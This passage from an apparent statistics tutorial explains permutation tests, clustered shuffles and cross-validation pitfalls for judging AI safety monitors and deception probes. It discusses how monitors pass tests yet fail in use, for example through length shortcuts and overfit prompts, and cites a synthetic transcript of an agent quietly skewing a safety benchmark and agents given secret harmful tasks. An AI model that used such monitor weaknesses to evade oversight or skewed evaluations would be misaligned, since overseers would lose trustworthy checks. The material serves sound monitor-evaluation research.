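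The best shuffled layer should score above 0.5 by chance. The textbook test set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 15 useless probes would average about 0.57 if they were independent. Neighbouring layers are correlated, and the four models' best shuffled layers in textbook style scored a little lower, between 0.51 and 0.56.

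The 0.622 came from Gemma 3 4B on the patients' questions. A real probe that scored 0.62 at its best layer would have looked promising next to 0.488 but unremarkable next to 0.622. The medical probes passed the stricter comparison, but Mishra and colleagues give no p-value and report only one shuffled result for each model and style. If each result came from a single shuffle, the usual formula could not give a p-value below 1/2. A proper test would need at least 19 shuffles and would keep the best layer's score from each.

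### One p-value for five representations

Even a proper test can't show which of several probes is best. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) collected 636 short sentences that express states of mind, from despair to compassion, and scored each from −5 to 5. Zhao used ridge regression to predict the scores from each of five representations, the lists of numbers that different models produce for a sentence. Zhao then shuffled the scores 200 times, using the same 20 training and test splits each time. No shuffle matched the real result for any representation, so all five had the same p-value, 1/201, or about 0.005.

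The representations differed in quality, with r² ranging from 0.63 to 0.79. Their p-values are the same because each depends only on how many shuffles did at least as well as the real data, which was zero every time. With 2,000 shuffles, the same five representations would probably all have p-values close to 0.0005.

Unequal p-values wouldn't give a reliable ranking either, because each one compares a representation with chance rather than with another representation. To compare two representations, a researcher can directly test the difference in their average prediction errors. The test randomly swaps or keeps the two errors for each sentence, then recomputes the difference in averages.

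Zhao also predicted the scores from counts of words and word pairs, which gave an r² of 0.44. With 636 sentences, those counts would almost certainly get the same p-value of 0.005, so passing the test doesn't show that a representation contains anything beyond vocabulary. For one of the five representations, Zhao had chosen the layer in an earlier sweep that used the labels, and the shuffles did not repeat the sweep. Strictly speaking, that representation's p-value is therefore too low, though chance is unlikely to explain an r² of 0.78.

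### Monitors that pass the test and fail in use

The language model that rewrote the medical answers tended to make the correct ones longer. On the rewritten test questions, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77, not far below the probes. Label shuffling can't detect this shortcut, because the labels are related to length.

Mishra and colleagues also trained and tested probes on the original answers, where counting words was almost useless (0.52). The probes' mean AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.653. They conclude that the probes don't just measure length, and the 0.653 supports that, but the probes lost nearly half of their margin over chance without the rewriting.

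Results on MedMCQA, a second collection of exam questions, also suggest that the rewriting mattered. The probes' AUROC there was only 0.56 without retraining. Rewriting 100 of the questions to resemble the training set, but not the answers, made no difference. The AUROC rose to 0.73 when the language model that had written the training data rewrote the answers too.

A simple safeguard is to score the transcripts by word count alone, much as the nuisance classifier in *Excess Separability* scored surface features. Another is to remove the length shortcut from the data. Ivanova and colleagues did this in a task where monitors predicted whether a language model was about to finish reasoning. Longer reasoning is usually closer to its end, so they balanced the two classes within each band of 500 tokens. They tested the monitors on maths puzzles, including a second set trained on a mixture of non-mathematical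 tasks. Even with this change of task, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, which makes length an unlikely explanation.

With twelve transcripts, the team could pair each harmful one with a harmless one of similar length and swap labels only within pairs, much as in the local permutation test. The p-value then can't go below 1/64.

Probes can also depend on the topic or wording of prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them, and those nine probes would easily pass a label-shuffling test. But the AUROC of the standard probe, which was trained on factual statements after honest and deceptive prompts, ranged from 0.984 on one dataset down to 0.374 on another, where it usually scored honest answers above deceptive ones. That result might still be significant in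 a two-sided permutation test, because the scores and labels are related, though in the wrong direction. The standard probe also flagged fiction and a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The probes could also be responding to the prompts' wording, because a new prompt changes both the wording and the kind of deception it describes.

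They also made synthetic test data for 16 kinds of deception, worded differently from the training prompts. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked among the top three on that kind's test data, compared with about 3 expected by chance. So some of the effect does depend on the meaning of the prompts.

Natarajan and colleagues raised AUROC by an average of 0.108 by choosing the best specialised probe for each of the ten datasets, but they chose using the test data. A single probe chosen on separate examples raised AUROC by 0.032. The larger gain was not all luck, since the best of the 16 specialised probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

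Prompt optimization can make a monitor worse on new data without changing its p-value on the old data. Storf and colleagues optimized their prompts on two sets of 1,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 transcripts from agents running real code. They measured partial AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 20% and is scaled so that chance gives 0.1 and perfect separation gives 1. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.866 on the test data when they chose it on one synthetic set, and 0.853 when they chose it on the other.

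Only one of the heavier methods, manual refinement on one of the synthetic sets, brought a significant further gain. The others made no significant difference or made the monitor worse. Storf and colleagues concluded from reading examples that the extra optimization was fitting quirks of the synthetic transcripts. Label shuffling on those transcripts would not have shown this, because a monitor that scores far above chance gets the smallest attainable p-value both before and after such overfitting. They also found that the ranking of candidate prompts stabilized only at about 1,000 transcripts. Twelve transcripts may be enough to show that the best of 15 prompts beats chance, but not to identify the best one.

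### Control tasks

Control tasks, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), are another way to check probes with random labels. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe that identifies parts of speech finds them in a language model's activations or merely memorises them word by word. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe that can recognise "cat" can learn that word's label in training and apply it in test sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

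Label shuffling gives every example its own random label, so there is no rule to carry over from training to test. Even a very flexible probe will score around chance on held-out data, which doesn't show that it can't memorise. A control task has an arbitrary rule that does carry over. If the probe learns this rule well, its success on the real task may also come from memorising. Selectivity measures how large this problem could be, but it is not a p-value.

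To check a safety monitor, the team could give each type of task a random label and train a probe to predict the labels from some of the transcripts. If the probe also predicts them correctly for new transcripts of the same types, it can recognise the type of task. A monitor trained on harmful transcripts that are mostly about file deletion may then be detecting file deletion rather than harm. This test needs several transcripts of each type, so twelve transcripts would cover only a few types.

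### False alarms

An AUROC can be significant even if the monitor would raise far too many false alarms. Suppose one harmless transcript gets the highest score of the twelve, followed by all six harmful ones and then the other five harmless ones. The AUROC is 30/36, or 0.83, and p is 30/924, or 0.032. But any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful transcript also flags the harmless one at the top.

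Even a small false-alarm rate adds up. At 1%, a developer with 10,000 harmless transcripts a day gets 100 false alarms a day. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% confidence limit,

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Harmless cases, none with an alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
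|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 independent harmless cases with no alarms, or about 470 with one alarm. Ordinary logs can supply that many. The same limits apply if the team sets the threshold at the highest score among these cases and sounds an alarm only above it, provided it did not also use the cases to choose the monitor.

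The detection rate is harder to establish because measuring it requires harmful cases. Even if the monitor catches all six harmful transcripts, the lower 95% confidence limit on its detection rate is only 61%.

These limits apply only to the kind of transcript the team tested. Mishra and colleagues found that the best threshold for a probe on Llama 3 8B was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual writing. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than not in every style, so its AUROCs did not show how much the best threshold would change between styles.

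Ivanova and colleagues had a similar problem when they used chemistry questions to choose a threshold for GPT-5.2 and then applied it to maths puzzles. The model had to judge whether the reasoning was about to end. This was true in half the cases, but with that threshold the model answered yes in 93% of them.

### Uncertain labels

All these tests treat the recorded labels as given, but for intentional misbehaviour the right label is often a matter of opinion. In one synthetic transcript from the study by Storf and colleagues, an agent finds duplicate questions in a safety benchmark and keeps the easier version of each, which makes the models it is evaluating look safer. The agent tells the user what it did. The dataset labels this as scheming because the language model that wrote the transcript had to include covert misbehaviour, but a reviewer who saw only the transcript might reasonably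 call it a poor decision that the agent reported openly.

Storf and colleagues used stricter labels for their test data. A transcript counted as scheming only if the agent had received a secret harmful task and a program confirmed that it had completed the task. They excluded about 49% of the runs with a secret task because the agent did not complete it. This makes the positive labels more certain, but the test doesn't measure how well the monitor detects failed attempts. The agents were also following instructions, and an agent that developed a secret harmful goal on its own might behave differently.

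Random labeling errors don't invalidate a permutation test, but they make real patterns harder to find. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates the truly harmful transcripts from the truly harmless ones, but one of the six labels in each class is wrong. If the order within each true class is random, p is at most 0.05 only 72% of the time, whereas with correct labels it would always be 1/924.

Systematic errors are worse because they can produce a low p-value. If reviewers tend to label long transcripts as harmful, a monitor that measures length will predict their labels well, and the test will correctly find a relation between the monitor's scores and the labels. More transcripts labeled by the same reviewers would only strengthen that result.

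Correcting the labels can introduce another error. If a team rereads only the transcripts its monitor got wrong and changes the labels that seem doubtful, it moves the labels towards the monitor's scores. The team doesn't make the same corrections for the shuffled runs, so the p-value comes out too low. Somebody who has not seen the scores should settle any disputed labels before the test.

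## When the examples come in groups

So far we have mostly treated the twelve transcripts as twelve separate pieces of evidence, but teams seldom collect data that way. Writing a scenario may take a day and running an agent through it a few minutes, so a team that has written one scenario usually runs it several times. A group, which statisticians call a cluster, is a set of examples with a common origin, such as a scenario, prompt or person. If a team ignores the groups and shuffles the labels one transcript at a time, its p-value can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

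Several answers to one prompt share its topic and wording. Paraphrases of a transcript, and synthetic copies that a language model writes from it, share nearly all of its content and normally get the same label. A contrasting pair is a group whose two examples have opposite labels. For example, a team might run one scenario twice, once with a secret instruction to sabotage the work and once without. Natarajan and colleagues trained their deception probes on pairs of this kind.

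In all these cases, scores within a group tend to be similar, and the labels follow the groups in some regular way. Individual transcripts are then not exchangeable, even if the monitor's scores are unrelated to harm.

### The twelve transcripts collected in two ways

Suppose the twelve transcripts come from four scenarios, with three runs of each. In two of the scenarios the agent did harm every time, and in the other two it never did. A monitor the team fixed in advance separates the classes perfectly. Shuffling the labels across individual transcripts allows 924 labelings and gives p = 1/924, or 0.001. But nearly all of those labelings split a scenario between the two classes, which the team's data collection could not have produced. Only 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 labelings give all three runs of each scenario the same label, so the correct p-value is 1/6, or 0.167.

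To see why the larger figure is right, imagine a monitor that reacts to the scenario and not to harm, and gives the three runs of each scenario almost the same score. Only the order of the four scenarios then matters. The two harmful scenarios score highest by chance one time in six, and the team then gets an AUROC of 1 and, from shuffling runs singly, a p-value of 0.001. Any other order gives an AUROC of at most 0.75 and a p-value of at least 0.09. Shuffling runs singly therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 16.7% when the nominal rate is 5%.

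With four scenarios in total, no monitor can reach p = 0.05, even if each scenario is run a hundred times. Three scenarios of each kind are just enough, as with single transcripts. With four of each, p can be as low as 0.014.

Now suppose the twelve transcripts form six matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless version of one scenario. The monitor gives the harmless versions scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and gives each harmful version one point more than its partner. The harmful version scores higher in all six pairs, but the AUROC over all 36 harmful-harmless comparisons is only 21/36, or 0.58. Shuffling the labels individually gives p = 323/924, or 0.35, so the team would probably discard the monitor.

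The permitted relabelings here swap labels within pairs, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. Only the real labeling reaches 21 of 36, so p = 1/64, or 0.016. The scores vary mostly from scenario to scenario, but every scenario supplies one transcript to each class, so this variation can't favour either class in the real data. When labels are shuffled individually, some shuffles put both versions of the high-scoring scenarios in the harmful class, which spreads out the null distribution and hides the small, consistent difference within pairs.

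### The design effect

The size of the error depends on how alike the scores within a group are. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same group. The sum of m scores from one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², so their average has variance

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the scores were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. When all groups are the same size and each has a single label, dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would carry the same information.

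With 200 transcripts, ten from each of 20 scenarios, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The transcripts therefore give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Running the same scenarios more times adds little. With 100 runs of each, the 2,000 transcripts would be equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and the limit for any number of runs is 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the original 200 transcripts over 40 scenarios, with five from each, would raise the equivalent number from 54 to 91.

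For matched pairs, the correlation has the opposite effect. The difference between two scores from one pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), but shuffling the scores individually treats it as 2σ². If ρ is positive, the null distribution is therefore too wide and p is too large. A negative ρ, which makes p too small, could arise if a language model scored both versions side by side and raised one score whenever it lowered the other.

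A team can use the design effect to plan how many scenarios to write, but calculating it requires a value for ρ, and an estimate of ρ from four scenarios is very poor. Shuffling in a way that takes the groups into account doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

### Which shuffle fits which groups

| Labels within a group | Shuffle | Condition if the null hypothesis is true | Twelve transcripts | Smallest attainable p-value |
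|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Whole groups | The groups are exchangeable | Four scenarios of three | 1/6 |
| Mixed | Labels within each group | Examples in the same group are exchangeable | Three scenarios, each with two harmful and two harmless | 1/216 |
| One of each | Signs of the differences within pairs | Each difference is as likely to be negative as positive | Six pairs | 1/64 |

The two main ways to permute grouped examples come from brain imaging, where Winkler and colleagues defined them in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (2014). Under within-block exchangeability, the researcher permutes observations only inside their own block. Under whole-block exchangeability, the researcher swaps entire blocks and keeps the order inside each one.

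When groups differ in size, the team can still shuffle one label per group and copy it to every transcript in the group, provided that group size is unrelated to harm. If harmful scenarios tend to produce more transcripts, for instance because the agent retries after a failure, the team should shuffle labels only among scenarios with the same number of transcripts.

Shuffling within groups uses only the groups that contain both labels. If a team samples ten answers to each of thirty prompts, and for 25 prompts all ten answers are harmless, those 25 prompts drop out of the comparison. Shuffling within groups also changes the null hypothesis. The test can show that a monitor distinguishes harmful from harmless answers to the same prompt, but differences between prompts no longer count for or against the monitor.

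Flipping the sign of a pair's difference is the same as swapping its labels. A team can also flip signs to compare two monitors on the same transcripts. Chandrahas's library checks every pattern of signs for up to twelve items, which is 4,096 patterns for twelve transcripts. If the transcripts come from four scenarios, however, the team has to flip all the signs in a scenario together, which leaves 16 patterns and a one-sided p-value of at least 0.06.

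Some data have groups inside groups. A team might write two families of scenarios, each with one harmful and one harmless scenario, and run every scenario three times. The test can then swap labels only between whole scenarios in the same family, which gives four relabelings. Winkler and colleagues cover such hierarchies in *Multi-level block permutation* (2015). They found that the method controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another. It unavoidably loses some power because it permits fewer shuffles, but they expect the loss to be small in large datasets.

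A team that trains its monitor on the grouped transcripts should also keep each group in one fold during cross-validation. If two runs of a harmful scenario are in the training folds and the third is in the test fold, a probe can score well by recognising the scenario. Splitting a contrasting pair can instead push the AUROC below 0.5, because a probe trained on the harmful version will tend to score its harmless partner as harmful too.

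### Classifiers that recognised people instead of disease

Many medical researchers train classifiers to diagnose Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings, and each participant may contribute a hundred. A record-wise split assigns recordings to the training and test sets at random, so the same people appear in both and the classifier can recognize them. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in one set. A review of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements found that 28 had split by record.

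Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used a shuffle to measure how much a classifier gains from recognising individual participants, which they call identity confounding. They gave each participant a random diagnosis, copied it to all of that person's recordings, and then split the data by record. A classifier trained on these labels can't learn anything about Parkinson's disease, but it can learn to match each voice to its assigned diagnosis. Without identity confounding, the shuffled AUROCs would centre on 0.5.

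For voice recordings from 22 participants, the AUROCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly identifying people and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's disease. A finger-tapping task with 22 participants also showed strong identity confounding, but its real AUROC lay in the tail of the null distribution, which is evidence that the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

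If the researchers had shuffled the recordings individually, the null distribution for the voice data would have centred on 0.5, and an AUROC near 0.95 would have looked like overwhelming evidence. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, an earlier account of the method, that such a test has a different null hypothesis, which is that the classifier recognises neither the disease nor the person. Rejecting that hypothesis would be correct but of no use for diagnosis, because the classifier might recognise only the person.

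They also give a formal test for identity confounding. Its statistic is the median AUROC over many participant-wise label shuffles. To get a null distribution for that median, the researcher shuffles the feature rows among all recordings, which breaks the link between features and participants, and repeats the full set of label shuffles each time. With 99 feature shuffles and 100 label shuffles, this takes 9,900 refits, plus the 100 on the original features.

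Little and colleagues argued in 2017 that when people differ a lot, splitting by subject can leave the classifier without examples it needs, so the lower accuracy may reflect poor training rather than the removal of a leak. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their data but concluded that it could not explain the gap on its own. The shuffled AUROC of 0.95 is hard to explain without a leak, since the shuffled labels contained no medical information. Chaibub Neto's team recommends splitting by subject and recruiting more people. The shuffled AUROCs tended to fall as the number of participants grew, because there were more individuals to tell apart.

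The participant-wise shuffle works like a control task because the random labels carry over from training to test. A team can run it on a monitor by shuffling by scenario instead of by participant.

### Shuffling diagnoses in EEG studies

Participants' labels also need care when a single recording yields hundreds of examples. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, and researchers commonly cut it into segments of a few seconds. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested classifiers that use the internal activations of large pretrained EEG models and so closely resemble probes on language models. For two of the models, BIOT and REVE, Zare shuffled the labels and refitted, using 100 shuffles for each result.

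| Task and model | What Zare shuffled | AUROC | Shuffled AUROCs, mean ± SD | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure, REVE | Segments within each patient | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | Participants' diagnoses | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE (averaged per participant) | Participants' diagnoses | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
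| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | Participants' diagnoses | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE (averaged per participant) | Participants' diagnoses | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |
| Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or healthy, REVE (averaged per participant) | Participants' diagnoses | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0.0099 |

The standard deviations show what the groups cost. If labels are random and n₁ and n₂ independent examples fall in the two classes, the AUROC has a standard deviation of

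√((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)).

The comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people used 13,170 segments from 65 participants, 36 with Alzheimer's disease and 29 without. The standard deviation would be about 0.005 if the segments were independent, and 0.073 for 65 independent scores. Zare found 0.073 for BIOT, so by this measure the segments provided about as much information as one score per person.

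If the segments were independent, BIOT's AUROC of 0.687 for telling the two dementias apart would be more than 30 standard deviations above chance. But when labels were shuffled by whole participant, one labeling in a hundred did at least as well. For REVE on the same task, nine in a hundred did. Zare's main figure for REVE on this task is higher, 0.767, but it comes from scoring segments separately. Zare ran the permutation test only on a version that averages each participant's segments first, so the test doesn't cover the 0.767.

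Zare drew the folds for the dementia tasks to balance the real diagnoses, then reused those folds for the shuffled diagnoses, which they balance less well. This probably widens the null distribution a little and makes the p-values slightly too high.

The seizure task needed shuffling within patients, because all 23 patients contributed segments from both during and between seizures. A seizure usually lasts much longer than a four-second segment, so neighbouring segments tend to share a label and resemble one another. Shuffling segments one at a time does not account for this, so the standard deviation of 0.010 is probably too small. This hardly matters for the result, because the AUROC varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.183, which gives the average of 23 patients a standard error of roughly 0.04, and 0.793 is still far above 0.5.

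Zare compared REVE with a classifier that used handcrafted features by computing one difference in AUROC per patient and flipping the signs of these differences in a permutation test. REVE's AUROC was 5.4 percentage points higher on average (p = 0.088), so the test did not establish which was better, even with 9,712 segments from 23 patients.

Shuffling by participant requires knowing which participant each example came from. A Korean collection in the study has 1,379 recordings from 1,155 patients but no patient identifiers, so Zare split it by recording and repeated the comparison on 172 recordings marked as free of overlap. A team that stages agent transcripts should record which scenario and prompt each one came from, since this may be impossible to work out later.

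Whole datasets can also act as groups. With each of the five pretrained models in the study, one could tell perfectly (AUROC 1.000) whether a recording came from the Korean collection or from another one. The same problem can arise for a monitor when a team stages all its harmful transcripts and takes all its harmless ones from ordinary logs. If staged and logged transcripts differ in anything besides harmfulness, the team has only two groups. Two groups allow only two relabelings, so p can't go below 0.5, however many transcripts there are.

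### Agreement within 38 kinds of question

Sometimes groups are already known to differ, and the researcher wants to know whether anything remains once those differences are set aside. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 15,000 questions in which wrong answers matter more on some questions than on others. Language models judged how much each wrong answer matters. To check those judgments, 25 students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking.

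That figure could have come from the mixture of sources alone. If people and language models agree only that medical mistakes are worse than mistakes in algebra puzzles, the correlation over the whole set will be high even if they disagree completely about which medical mistakes are worst. Lei and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 38 groups by source and by whether the question could be answered, and shuffled the language models' costs only within each group. This preserves all the differences between groups. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so p = 1/10,000.

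The agreement thus extends to individual questions, but the p-value doesn't show how much of the 0.71 comes from agreement at that level. Lei and colleagues do not report the average correlation after shuffling, which would show how much agreement the groups produce by themselves. If that average were 0.65, the benchmark's costs would depend mostly on subject area, whereas if it were 0.2, they would depend mostly on the particular question.

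The same shuffle works for a monitor that covers several kinds of task. It is then the local permutation test with the kind of task held fixed. It tests whether the monitor can tell harmful payments from harmless ones, not just payments from calendar entries.

### Clustered standard errors

Groups distort error bars in the same way as p-values. The usual standard error of a monitor's accuracy treats every transcript as independent. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each group:

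SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_g [Σ_{i in g} (sᵢ − s̄)]²),

where sᵢ is the score of example i, s̄ is the average over all n examples and g runs over the groups. If deviations within a group have the same sign, they accumulate before the squaring and the standard error grows. Suppose a monitor is right about every transcript in three of the four scenarios and wrong about all three in the fourth. Its accuracy is 0.75. The usual standard error is 0.125, and the clustered one is 0.217.

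Evan Miller proposed clustered standard errors for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Benchmarks often have several questions about one passage, and evaluators often sample several answers to one question. According to Chandrahas, Miller found that the clustered standard error can be more than three times the usual one. The variance is then more than nine times as large, so a benchmark of 900 questions would provide as much information as fewer than 100 independent questions.

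Chandrahas's library computes its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups with replacement. This works well with many groups. With two harmful and two harmless scenarios, one resample in eight contains only one class, so its AUROC is undefined.

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, used the same kind of bootstrap to rank 13 language models by the speed of the code they write. One of their two sets has ten problems, each in seven programming languages, for 70 combinations. Results for the same problem are correlated across languages, so they resampled whole problems. On this set, 21 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly in speed, compared with 42 on the other set, which has 99 problems. GPT-5.4 mini's code took at least 2.6 times as long to run as the top-ranked model's, but the difference was not significant, partly because GPT-5.4 mini had solved only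 24 of the 70 combinations.

Rua and colleagues also tested whether the models differ at all, by shuffling the models' names separately in each combination of problem and language. If a model tends to choose the same algorithm for a problem in every language, this shuffle breaks a dependence in the real data, and p may be too low. The differences in speed would probably remain significant, since their p-values were below 0.001, but this is less certain for the difference in memory use on the ten problems (p = 0.02). Shuffling the names once per problem and applying the result to all seven languages would preserve the dependence, though it would be awkward where models had solved different combinations.

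### A handful of groups, and groups that vary unequally

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups, and with four or six they tend to be too small. In *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017) developed a test for data with few groups and many examples in each. The researcher estimates the quantity of interest separately in each group, then flips the signs of the estimates.

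Suppose a team tests a monitor, fixed in advance, on six scenarios that each have plenty of harmful and harmless transcripts. The AUROC minus 0.5 for each scenario is 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and −0.02, an average of 0.13. Of the 64 ways to assign signs to these numbers, only two give an average at least that high: the actual signs, and the same signs with the last number made positive. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

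The test requires the groups to be independent, and each group's estimate to be distributed symmetrically around zero if the null hypothesis is true. The symmetry becomes approximately correct as the groups get larger, even if their number stays the same. One scenario may give a much noisier estimate than another, and transcripts within a scenario may depend on one another to a limited extent. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs at least five groups, and a two-sided test needs at least six. Every group must also contain both harmful and harmless transcripts, because an AUROC compares the two. The test therefore can't be used on four scenarios that are each wholly harmful or wholly harmless.

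Shuffling whole groups has another weakness when harmful groups vary more than harmless ones. Suppose the team averages the monitor's scores within each scenario, then compares the mean of those averages between harmful and harmless scenarios. Shuffling tests whether the two sets of averages have the same distribution. If they have equal means but different spreads, the null hypothesis is false even though the monitor scores harmful scenarios no higher on average.

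With n₁ harmful and n₂ harmless scenarios, whose averages have variances σ₁² and σ₂², the difference in means has variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. Shuffling gives a variance of about σ₁²/n₂ + σ₂²/n₁, with the sample sizes exchanged. The two variances are equal when n₁ = n₂. A team might instead have 20 harmful scenarios whose averages have a standard deviation of 3, and 200 harmless ones with a standard deviation of 1. The true variance is then 0.455, but the shuffles give 0.095. A one-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would wrongly find a higher mean for the harmful scenarios about 23% of the time.

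Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, correct this by studentizing the score, which means dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error,

T = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the scenario averages in each class. The team recomputes the whole fraction for every shuffle, so the denominator adjusts along with the numerator. If the two distributions are identical, the test is still exact. If only the means are equal, its false-alarm rate approaches the nominal one as the number of scenarios grows. With 20 harmful scenarios that is a reasonable approximation. With two it is no protection, because a variance estimated from two averages is mostly noise.

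## When the scores share training data, prompts or raters

A monitor's scores can depend on one another even if every transcript comes from a different scenario. In cross-validation, the probes that score different transcripts are trained on mostly the same data. A prompted monitor uses the same few examples for every case it scores. Eighteen ratings of one transcript all depend on its content.

Refitting on shuffled labels accounts for dependence that the learning procedure creates, because each shuffled run recreates it. It does not correct for counting one observation many times. Suppose a language model rates each of the twelve transcripts 18 times, and the team treats the 216 ratings as separate examples. There are about 6 × 10⁶³ ways to shuffle their labels, so the p-value can be extremely small. But the evidence still comes from twelve transcripts, whose labels can be shuffled in only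 924 ways.

### Folds that share training data

If the team divides the twelve transcripts into six folds of one harmful and one harmless transcript, any two of the six probes share eight of their ten training transcripts. One odd transcript can distort five of the six probes. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out how this affects the average error. With n examples and m in each fold, its variance is

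σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ,

where σ² is the variance of one error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. Errors in one fold are related because one probe makes them both. Errors in different folds are related because the training sets overlap, and because each fold's test examples help to train the other probes.

Even small covariances can increase the variance substantially. If σ² = 0.25 and both covariances are 0.02 (a correlation of only 0.08), the variance for the twelve transcripts is 0.039. The usual formula, σ²/n, gives 0.021.

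The team can't simply estimate the covariances from its errors and correct for them. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimate of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. An unbiased estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors, and the expected value of each product includes the square of the true average error, which is unknown. The unknown square cancels only if the weights add up to zero. To match the formula for the variance, though, the weights have to add up to

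1/n + (m − 1)/n + (n − m)/n = 1.

The proof also covers leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example. Repeating the cross-validation with different folds doesn't help, because the new errors come from the same data. In simulations of linear regression with 30 inputs and ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. When the data contained outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with many examples.

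A permutation test doesn't need an estimate of the variance, because every shuffled run has the same overlap between folds as the real run. But the null distribution shows only how much scores vary when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so it can't be used as an error bar for an AUROC of 0.81 measured with the real labels.

Label shuffling also can't show which of two training procedures is better, because neither can learn anything from shuffled labels. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences between the procedures' errors, as a team might do for two fixed monitors, ignores the shared training data. Bengio and Grandvalet's result applies to these differences too.

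Many researchers instead use a binomial test, which treats the cross-validated predictions as independent coin tosses. In *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, Ali and Olivetti compared it with label shuffling on simulated datasets of 10 to 100 examples, with 1,000 datasets per comparison. When the two classes did not differ, the binomial test's false alarm rate exceeded the nominal 5% and increased with the number of folds. The test also missed fewer real differences, as any test that rejects more readily would.

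### When chance is zero

Leave-one-out cross-validation can change the chance level. For example, a rule might always predict the more common class in its training set, which is drawn from six harmful and six harmless transcripts. When the team leaves out a harmful transcript, five harmful and six harmless ones remain, so the rule predicts "harmless". When the team leaves out a harmless one, the rule predicts "harmful". It is wrong all twelve times, so its chance level is 0% rather than 50%.

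The opposite rule, which predicts the rarer class in the training set, is right all twelve times. A binomial test gives a p-value of 1/4,096, although the rule doesn't use the transcripts' text. Label shuffling gives p = 1, because the rule is right all twelve times under all 924 labelings.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that ordinary learning methods have a milder version of this problem. If µ is the average label in a dataset of N examples, leaving out an example with label y changes the average label in the training set to

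(µN − y)/(N − 1).

With harmful coded as 1 and harmless as 0, leaving out one of the twelve transcripts makes the average label of the other eleven 5/11 if it was harmful and 6/11 if it was harmless. A model that gets little useful information from its inputs tends to predict close to this training average, so it gives harmful transcripts slightly lower scores than harmless ones.

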